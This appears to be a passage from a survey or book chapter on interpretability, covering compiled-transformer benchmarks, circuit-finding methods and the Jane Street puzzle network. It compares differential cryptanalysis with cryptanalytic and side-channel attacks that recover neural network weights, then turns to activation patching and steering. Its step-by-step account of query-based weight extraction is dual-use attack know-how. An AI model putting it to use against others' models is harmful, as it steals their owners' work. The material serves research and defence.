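"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make its networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. The x-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the uncompressed network. The uncompressed network had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store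 the place as a single number. The program's annotations therefore no longer described how the network sorted, even though its answers were still correct.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow the compiled ones step by step. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which a network is run on two texts and one component's output on the first text is replaced with its output on the second. Suppose the first text is "xacx", the second is "aaxa", and the component computes *is_x*. Under the program, the network's answers should change to 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4.

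Training penalizes the network if its answers after such a swap differ from the program's. It also penalizes wrong answers when nothing has been swapped. Finally, it penalizes any change in the answers after a swap in a component outside the circuit, the part of the network meant to carry out the program. An earlier method lacked this last penalty, and components outside the circuit ended up affecting the output.

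The 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap test every time on validation data. Gupta and colleagues also compared the weight distribution in one layer of the x-counting network with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the new network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

Other tests were less reassuring. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with zeros, some components outside the circuits mattered. When they replaced everything outside the x-counting circuit with its average value, no answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, though 84 percent stayed within 0.25. They point out that replacing so much at once can push any network into states it never normally enters, but concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true".

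### How well methods find the circuit

Circuit-finding methods try to identify which of a network's connections belong to the circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG averages gradients from several points to get a better estimate. Subnetwork probing learns which connections or components it can switch off without changing the output.

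Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well and that plain EAP did worst. The gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. If so, EAP's low score is due more to how the networks were trained than to EAP itself.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran these methods on 16 networks, chosen so that no two were closely related. The table gives median scores. AUROC is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. For precision and recall, each method could select no more connections than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of the selected connections that are in the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that were selected.

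| | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The AUROC figures look much better than the others because circuits are small. If a network has 262 connections and 15 are in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.96 means that an average of about ten wrong connections rank above each right one, so the top 15 could contain many mistakes.

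A method can also reproduce a network's behaviour without finding the planted circuit. The version of subnetwork probing that selects connections was second only to ACDC at preserving behaviour, but it found only about half of the circuit. For real language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, preserved behaviour is often the only score available. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, therefore scores them on real models by preserved behaviour and reports AUROC only for a network trained to have a known circuit.

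Tan and colleagues also trained a neural network on 25 cases with known circuits to recognise circuits in networks it hadn't seen, much as a probe learns from labelled activations. Its AUROC was about 0.95, but its precision was 0.53 and its recall 0.46, so it didn't beat ACDC or either version of EAP.

They also found weaknesses in the benchmark. Of the 84 InterpBench networks they considered, 48 had the same circuits as 8 others, and one was defective. When they tried to add networks for 30 more programs, 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

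### Explaining the parts

Finding a circuit does not show what its parts do. *FIND* (2023), an early benchmark for automating that explanation, tested how well automated systems could describe functions of known structure by querying them, without seeing inside. It concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to do even high-level interpretability work reliably on their own.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the correct circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. For each of 163 components, an agent inspected the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test this by intervention. The best of four models chose the correct label from five options for 79 percent of components, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common label.

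The agents' written descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1, although the best agent correctly described the overall task of 83 percent of the networks. Agents also saw examples of inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes have worked out the task without understanding the components. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles but then designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never reached a conclusion.

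### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street's puzzle network was also built around a program, but solvers had to find out which one. The network takes a short text and returns 0 for almost any input, including the supplied example, "vegetable dog". The firm's account describes how Alex, a university student, solved it.

Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have set them by hand. He started with the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers from the rest of the network with 16 fixed targets. For each number v and target x, they compute

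ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it returns 1 only if every number matches. Alex could read the targets from the constants in the second-to-last layer, but he didn't know what text would produce them.

He tried to work backwards by turning the network into a set of equations. He cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging neurons that only passed values along, but the solver still did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. After a day, it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 and could get no further.

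Alex reasoned that the designer probably wouldn't choose a puzzle that could be solved by search, because it wouldn't be interesting. He therefore suspected a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking value. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical cycles, which also suggested a hash function. He fed texts into the network, separately computed several common hashes of the same texts, and found that the MD5 hashes matched activations near the end of the network.

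MD5 was Alex's crib, a guess about the program rather than the message, and he tested it with chosen inputs. He based the guess on what he knew about the people who built the network, just as the German analysts expected "Repeated to Moscow" because of what they knew about the senders.

The network stopped matching MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. To find out why, Alex wrote code that ran MD5 separately and searched the network for neurons with the same sequences of values as each MD5 variable. He traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits. A single byte can't hold a number above 255, so a length of 384 should have become the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. By including this error, he could write a version of MD5 that behaved as the network did.

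When Alex wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident and that the designers had been wrong about their own network. Anyone who graded explanations against the program the designers intended would have marked his more accurate description as a mistake.

The discovery didn't help Alex find the input. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, so trying texts at random was hopeless. But the puzzle contained hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words without success, but he found the answer using a longer list.

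Alex understood the network well enough to predict its output for any text, which meets one of the standards Sharkey and colleagues set for interpretability. He still couldn't work out from the weights which text would make it return 1, and needed a clue about the plaintext to find it.

### More than one correct explanation

Unlike a cryptogram, which has one correct message, a network built around a known program may have more than one correct explanation, because its finished weights may fit other programs equally well.

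In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

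The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the researchers couldn't tell even from this test which one the network used.

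The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Networks trained on many tasks may therefore be less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues found no network with just one reading.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several circuits for the same task that share few connections. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. Similarly, several keys can fit one of Shannon's short cryptograms. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not how often researchers' methods find them.

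Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always leave a single candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Components A and B both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the network's output is 1 if either component outputs 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone, so two circuits tie for smallest, with one component each.

Intervening on single components does settle it. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B. The circuit with only A wrongly predicts 0, and the circuit with only B makes the same mistake when B is set to 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In this case, more kinds of intervention help just as more ciphertext helps a codebreaker. But the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed interventions, so the available tests may leave more than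 one match.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts or controls the network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

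That reply works only if the competing explanations agree wherever someone relies on them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers companies that file an explanation of a model with a regulator. It varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. The explanation a company files could then depend on choices the regulator might never see.

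Because of non-uniqueness, a method may lose marks on benchmarks like InterpBench for finding a correct circuit that isn't the planted one. The penalty for outside components reduces this risk by making the network less likely to compute the same result outside the planted circuit. The components inside the circuit can still have more than one consistent interpretation.

### Programs that people can write

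Researchers can plant only programs that they know how to write. Tracr's language suits tasks that have one right answer, such as sorting or checking brackets. It can't express components that make some next words slightly more likely and others less likely, though such components are common in real language models. Most InterpBench networks do only one small task each.

Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such simple networks won't give accurate results on the largest language models. Their own EAP result is a reason for caution about this argument, since a method that relies on gradients may fail only because training made the gradients unusually small.

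There is some evidence that trained networks learn programs of this kind. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reverses Tracr's procedure by extracting programs, in a language like Tracr's, from small transformers that nobody had built around a known program. It often recovered short programs, including one that finds the majority symbol by counting, from networks that still worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. However, these networks were trained on formal problems, not ordinary text.

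## Recovering a network's weights with chosen inputs

Jane Street gave solvers its network's weights, but Carlini and colleagues recovered weights using only queries. They adapted their method from differential cryptanalysis, one of the main attacks on modern ciphers.

### Following a difference through a cipher

A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bits at a time by repeating a simple step, called a round, with a different piece of key material (a subkey) each time. SPECK-32/64, which the NSA published in 2013, encrypts 32 bits in 22 rounds. It splits them into a left half l and a right half r, and each round computes

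new l = ((l rotated right by 7 places) + r) ⊕ k

new r = (r rotated left by 2 places) ⊕ new l

Here k is the subkey, and ⊕ means XOR, applied to each pair of bits in the same position. The addition discards any carry beyond the 16th bit.

In differential cryptanalysis, the analyst encrypts two plaintexts that differ in chosen bits and follows the difference x ⊕ x′ from round to round. The subkey cancels, because (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Rotation moves the difference predictably. Only the addition has an uncertain effect on the difference, since changing one bit may or may not change the carry into the next.

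Suppose the plaintexts differ only in the left half's seventh bit from the right. The first round always turns this into a difference in the leftmost bit of each half. After that, the difference can take several paths. The table follows the most likely one described in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021). It shows differences in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, and probabilities multiplied as if the rounds were independent.

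| After round | Left difference | Right difference | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0040 | 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | 8000 | 8000 | 1 |
| 2 | 8100 | 8102 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8000 | 840a | 1/8 |
| 4 | 850a | 9520 | 1/128 |
| 5 | 802a | d4a8 | 1/8,192 |

By chance, any particular 32-bit difference would appear in about one pair in four billion, so a rate of one in 8,192 stands out. To attack six rounds, the analyst encrypts many pairs with the chosen difference, guesses part of the last subkey, and uses the guess to undo the sixth round. The right guess should produce the expected difference more often than the wrong ones.

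### A bend in the output

Carlini and colleagues treat a network's layers as the rounds of a cipher and compare the network's outputs on slightly different inputs. They assume that the network uses ReLU and that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

ReLU(z) has a slope of 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive, so a graph of a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces joined at bends. An input at which a neuron switches on or off is called a critical point. The attack finds these points and measures how the slope of the output changes there.

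Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The attacker holds x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. The output's slope is 0 near x₁ = 0 and 6 near x₁ = 1, so the output must bend somewhere in between. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval and finds a critical point at x₁ = 1/3.

The attacker then takes a tiny step ε from this point x in some direction Δ, takes the opposite step as well, and calculates

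[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

On a straight piece the result would be zero, but here it is 6 along x₁ and 2 along x₂. These numbers give the size of each change but not its sign, so the attacker also tries the diagonal direction (1, 1). The result would be 8 if the two weights had the same sign. It is 4, so the signs are opposite, and the slope jumps by (6, −2) as the neuron switches on.

This jump is the neuron's outgoing weight multiplied by its incoming weights, 2 × (3, −1). Dividing one component by the other cancels the outgoing weight and leaves the direction (3, −1). The neuron's value is zero at the critical point, so with weights (3, −1), its constant must be −3 × 1/3 = −1.

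The attacker still doesn't know how the scale divides between incoming and outgoing weights. The functions 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 2) give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them. The ambiguity doesn't matter for copying the network's behavior, because either version reproduces it exactly.

The other missing fact, which side of the bend the neuron is active on, does matter. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the example network also equals

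2·ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 2

This version has a neuron with the opposite weights, which is active on the opposite side and produces exactly the same bend. With only one neuron, the attacker can see that the output is flat on one side and conclude that the neuron is off there. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, and these could supply the extra terms. A neuron recovered with the wrong sign would then give the next layer the wrong inputs.

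If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually find one input that raises a neuron's value and another that lowers it, without changing the layer's other neurons. Only the change on the active side affects the output, which reveals the neuron's sign. In wider layers this generally isn't possible, so Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, 2ⁿ for n neurons.

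### Peeling off layers

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. They then treat those outputs as the inputs of a smaller network and attack its first layer in turn.

A search for bends finds critical points from all layers at once, so the attacker has to sort them by layer. With two inputs, the critical points of a first-layer neuron lie on a straight line, and calculating the neuron's weights from any point on it gives the same answer. The line for a later neuron changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer line, so the same calculation gives conflicting answers at different points. The attacker keeps the answers that recur.

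Inside the network, the attacker can't change a layer's inputs one at a time, so they move the network's input in random directions, calculate how each movement changes the layer they have already recovered, and solve linear equations for the next weights. At any one input, about half of the previous layer's neurons are typically off, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore combines partial answers from several critical points. Answers for the same neuron must match, up to a single common factor, on the weights they share, so a mismatch shows that the points belong to different neurons.

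Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer can become one in ten thousand in the second and make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits. Their results included these networks, with layer sizes listed from input to output:

| Layer sizes | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
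|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest took less than an hour, but it had only one hidden layer, and none of their networks had more than three.

### Deeper networks and less information

Trying every combination of signs is infeasible for a layer of 256 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with "neuron wiggling", which moves the input slightly from a critical point, first in a direction that affects the target neuron much more than the others and then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change on when active and blocks it when inactive, so the output usually changes more on the active side. A single point can give the wrong sign,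 so they combined evidence from 200 points per neuron. With this method and two others for the outermost layers, they found all the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million weights, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

However, that experiment started with the weights already known up to sign. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that existing methods generally failed to recover these weights after the third layer. Sometimes there were too few independent equations, and sometimes neurons from deeper layers gave consistent solutions that were mistaken for neurons in the current layer. After fixing both problems, they extracted networks end to end with eight hidden layers, each only eight neurons wide. The copies' outputs were within 0.04 percent of the originals on 73 percent of the input space. The network for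 classifying small colour photographs had about 25,000 parameters, but only about 500 of them came after the first layer.

Many services return only a label, such as "cat", and not the scores behind it. An attacker can still find the boundary in input space between two labels, which bends where a neuron switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovers weights from those bends. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

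Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that running time. The attack has to find inputs where each relevant neuron switches on or off, but they found neurons in trained networks that were on for practically every input. The number of queries needed to find an input that turns one off can grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on contributes to the next layer, and omitting it causes errors that can stop the attack. Ito and colleagues instead recover its weights from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy is accurate as long as the neuron stays on.

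A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks without any access to their internals (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. Each copy gave the same label as the original for over 98 percent of 100,000 inputs. The inputs were random noise, so this figure measures how well the copy matches the original in general, not how well it classifies digits or clothes.

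High agreement between a copy and the original network doesn't prove that the copy's weights are right. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) made copies of small networks that agreed with the originals on 98.9 to 99.9 percent of new inputs. Parts of their procedure used the originals' gradients, activations and weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When they ran the sign-finding step without access to the weights, the signs were less accurate, but the final copies still agreed closely with the originals. Later training on the original's labels can make up for wrong weights.

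The attacker may not need to know the architecture either. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess each layer's width, starting from one neuron, and use the attack's results to test the guess. If the guess is three neurons too high, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Their method needs the network's raw outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

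Carlini and colleagues considered the use of ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack. Many language models instead use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends to find. Cryptographers have started to attack these too, as in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) deals with a kind of MLP used in transformers, but it treats each block in isolation, and someone typing into a chatbot can't send chosen numbers straight to an internal block.

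Another obstacle is that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, whereas models often run in 16-bit (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). With fewer bits, rounding can hide the tiny output changes the attacker needs to measure.

### Why good ciphers resist

Shannon named two properties that a strong cipher should have. Confusion makes the relationship between the key and the ciphertext too complicated to exploit. Diffusion spreads the effect of each part of the plaintext over the whole ciphertext. Both come from repeating rounds. In the table for SPECK, a difference that was certain after one round has a probability of 1 in 8,192 after five, and SPECK has 17 more rounds. Designers of ciphers such as AES guarantee that any difference in the plaintext disturbs many S-boxes, the small components that make the cipher nonlinear.

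A ReLU network also alternates linear and nonlinear steps, but it is piecewise linear. In their 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues identify this as the crucial difference. Around almost any input x there is a region in which

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fδ

where F is a fixed table of numbers. As long as no neuron switches, all the layers together act as a single linear layer, however deep the network is. A cipher has no comparable region. The smallest possible change to its input is one bit, and within a few rounds that bit has disturbed many nonlinear components.

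At a critical point, a single neuron switches, so subtracting the slopes on the two sides leaves only that neuron's contribution. To do the same to a cipher, an analyst would need to disturb one S-box deep inside it and see the effect in the ciphertext without interference from the other S-boxes.

The attack also depends on choosing the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's proof that, for an attacker who has only a list of known inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits the list is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every list, though many real lists are easier than the worst case. An attacker who can choose inputs avoids this problem by placing queries on either side of a bend.

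### Measuring power instead of outputs

Another attack on ciphers measures a chip's power consumption, which depends slightly on the bits the chip is processing. In correlation power analysis, the attacker records a trace of the power consumed during each of many computations. For each guess at a small piece of the key, they predict how many bits will be 1 or will change at some step, and they keep the guess whose predictions best match the traces. Several researchers have used this method to recover some of a network's weights, usually from its first layers.

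Qaiss and colleagues tried to recover whole trained networks. They simulated traces with no noise to separate the basic difficulty from the practical problems of measurement. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a full AES key, but 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

Wrong guesses about a weight are harder to rule out than wrong guesses about an AES key, partly because networks have low diffusion, which also makes them vulnerable to chosen inputs. In AES, a wrong key guess changes the output of an S-box in a complicated way, so the predicted trace is clearly wrong. In a network, a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong product, and rounding may remove the difference. For example, half-precision (16-bit) numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. If the running total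 is 10 and two guesses for the next weight give products of 0.500 and 0.501, both totals round to 10.5, and the predicted traces are the same. The totals tend to grow as the network adds more products, which makes such collisions more common.

A second problem is that values vary less in the deeper layers, and the attack needs varied values to tell the guesses apart. A classifier gradually discards differences between its inputs, whereas a cipher keeps its intermediate values looking random. Real photographs worked better than the random inputs that earlier researchers had used, probably because they produced more variety in the deeper layers.

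However, an attacker can often use approximate weights, while an approximate key is generally useless for reading a message. A copy of the classifier made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network required 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network.

All these figures assume perfect measurements. Qaiss and colleagues also added noise at a level they estimated from an earlier physical experiment. With 12 million noisy traces of another trained image classifier, they recovered the exact values of only 34 percent of the weights in the first layer and less than 2 percent in the second.

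### What the weights leave unexplained

A successful extraction recovers a network's weights. An interpretability researcher with full access already has those and still has to understand the network. Extracting the weights of Jane Street's network would have given Alex nothing new, because he had already downloaded them.

Full access does have an advantage over queries, because it exposes parts of the network that rarely affect its output. Jane Street's network returns 0 for almost any text, so someone who could only query it would find hardly any changes in the output to measure. Any realistic number of queries may also miss a neuron that switches on or off only for very rare inputs, but a researcher with full access can read its weights.

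One thing that interpretability can take from this work is a list of differences between networks that mean nothing. Cryptanalysts needed the list to define what counts as a successful copy. Canales-Martínez and colleagues give four changes that leave every output the same:

- reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights;
- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
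- merging neurons that have identical incoming weights and constants;
- removing a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Biswas and colleagues add two more changes that leave the output the same when a network reveals only a label. Multiplying all the final scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, and neither does adding the same amount to each.

These changes affect some common measurements. In the example with one neuron, 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 2) are the same function, but the second neuron's activations are twice as large. A researcher who ranks neurons by the size of their weights or activations is therefore partly ranking arbitrary choices of scale. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't have this problem. Two networks can also look different when compared neuron by neuron when one is a reordered copy of the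 other.

Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons is not on the list, because it usually changes the network's output. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the network's computation depends on which directions its neurons represent. Reconstruction error doesn't single out an SAE's latents in this way, since rotating the SAE's dictionary leaves the error unchanged. Because of superposition, however, being singled out by the computation doesn't make each neuron meaningful.

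### Explaining a network that attacks a cipher

Cryptanalysts have also had to explain a neural network. In 2019, the cryptographer Gohr trained one to attack versions of SPECK with fewer rounds. It classified pairs of ciphertexts by whether their plaintexts had the starting difference shown in the table for SPECK or were random. The network did better than a calculation based on the probabilities of all possible output differences. With its help, Gohr reduced the estimated number of steps in an attack on 11 rounds from 2⁴⁶ to 2³⁸. But nobody knew what additional information the network used.

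Gohr had shown that the network could use some information beyond the difference between the two ciphertexts. XORing both ciphertexts with the same random string leaves their difference unchanged, yet after five rounds the network could tell the altered pairs from the originals 71 percent of the time. Benamira and colleagues confirmed this by training new networks on the differences alone. These networks were 90.6 percent accurate, slightly less than the calculation.

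Benamira and colleagues had generated the ciphertexts and kept the keys, so they could decrypt each pair one round at a time. In the five-round pairs that the network classified as real with high confidence, certain bits of the difference after round 3 nearly always had the same values. To test whether this pattern mattered, they selected pairs that had it after three rounds, encrypted them for two more, and gave them to the network, which classified 99.3 percent as real. About 87 percent of real pairs have the pattern, and the network correctly classifies about 90 percent of real pairs, so the pattern accounts for nearly all of the real pairs it identifies.

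The network doesn't have the key, but part of SPECK's earlier state can be computed without it. XORing the two halves of the ciphertext and rotating the result right by two places recovers the right half from one round earlier. Recovering the left half requires the subkey, but an analyst can try every possible value of the relevant bits.

Benamira and colleagues used this to build an equivalent without a neural network. They first estimated how often each difference occurs one round before the end, using 10 million pairs, as many as Gohr's network had trained on. For each new pair, their program undoes the last round with each of the 4,096 possible values of the relevant subkey bits, looks up the probability of each resulting difference, and averages these probabilities. It accepts the pair if the average is higher than random data would give.

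| Rounds | Output differences only | Gohr's network | Network-free equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |

Two different methods can be equally accurate, so Benamira and colleagues also compared individual answers. The program and the network agreed on 97.6 percent of 100,000 pairs after five rounds, and on 95 percent after six. If their mistakes after five rounds had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 87 percent. Some pairs are probably hard for any method, so even two different methods would agree more often than that, but the program clearly reproduces many of the network's mistakes.

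This is a more demanding test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because the explanation has to perform the network's task. The test doesn't show that the network follows the same steps, and nothing suggests that the network tries 4,096 subkeys one after another. The program also closes only about half of the gap between the first two columns at seven rounds, so part of the network's advantage there is still unexplained.

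## Inserting known features into a running network

Someone attacking a cipher can choose the input and see the output, but usually can't change anything in between. A researcher who has a network's weights can stop the computation at any layer, overwrite some of the activations and let it continue.

Arora's *The Hittite problem* compares this to spying on a government whose internal messages are encrypted. The spy can't read the messages, but can replace one with an old message picked at random and watch what the government does. If the country then runs short of food, the replaced message probably came from someone responsible for agriculture.

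### Patching one activation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with two prompts that differ in one fact. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which part of the model supplies the city, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation at one layer and position.
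2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and measure how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let z be the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome. The normalised effect of the patch is

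(z with patch − z for Colosseum) / (z for Eiffel Tower − z for Colosseum)

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write G for the effect of the patch and T for the total effect of changing the whole prompt, so the normalised effect is G divided by T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that z is −4 for the Colosseum prompt, 6 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, and 3 for the Colosseum prompt with the patch. Then G is 7, T is 10 and the normalised effect is 0.7. Patching any one of several places in the network can give 0.7, because later layers pass on what earlier layers computed.

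Probabilities would distort the size of a patch's effect. If a patch raises z from −4 to −1, the probability of Paris (counting only the two cities) rises from 2 to 27 percent. An equal step from −1 to 2 raises it to 88 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend including a measure such as the logit difference for this reason.

The direction of the patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. If patching the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", that activation was sufficient for the answer. If patching the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run removes "Paris", the original activation was necessary. In the small network where components A and B both copy the input and either can switch the output on, each component is sufficient but neither is necessary.

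### Differences in a cipher and in a network

Differential cryptanalysis also compares two runs, but the analyst can set the difference only at the start. In the attack on SPECK, the later differences depended on unknown carries, so the analyst could only estimate their probabilities and needed many pairs. With patching, the researcher sets the difference in the middle of the network, and one run shows its exact effect for that pair of prompts. Benamira and colleagues came close to this by selecting pairs with a particular difference after round 3 and encrypting them for two more rounds, which they could do only because they had the keys.

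If an analyst replaced a cipher's entire state after round 3 with the state from another message under the same key, the output would be the other message's ciphertext, so the swap would reveal nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the equivalent for language models, that patching every position in a layer always has a normalised effect of exactly 1 when the prompts have equal length. Only a partial swap can be informative. In a good cipher, a partial swap would give a ciphertext unrelated to either message, because diffusion spreads the change everywhere. A network can still give a meaningful answer after a partial swap, such as "Paris", so the researcher can tell what the swapped part contributed.

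### Vectors for known concepts

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Steering instead adds a vector for some concept, which researchers usually obtain by subtracting activations from contrasting prompts:

v = a(with the concept) − a(without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation during the run and α sets the strength. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. To make a vector for a single word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words.

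The subtraction removes what the prompts share, such as the request for information, but leaves all their differences in the vector. When Lindsey added the all-caps vector, Claude Opus 4.1 described it as relating to loudness or shouting, which capitals often convey. Lindsey acknowledges that such vectors may have meanings for the model other than the intended one.

### Asking a model what was inserted

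Lindsey, at Anthropic, used these vectors to test whether models can report on their own activations. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its network on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, a program added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the reply.

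Another model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to make sense, report an injection and name the right concept. The report could not come after the name, because a model that had already named the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words.

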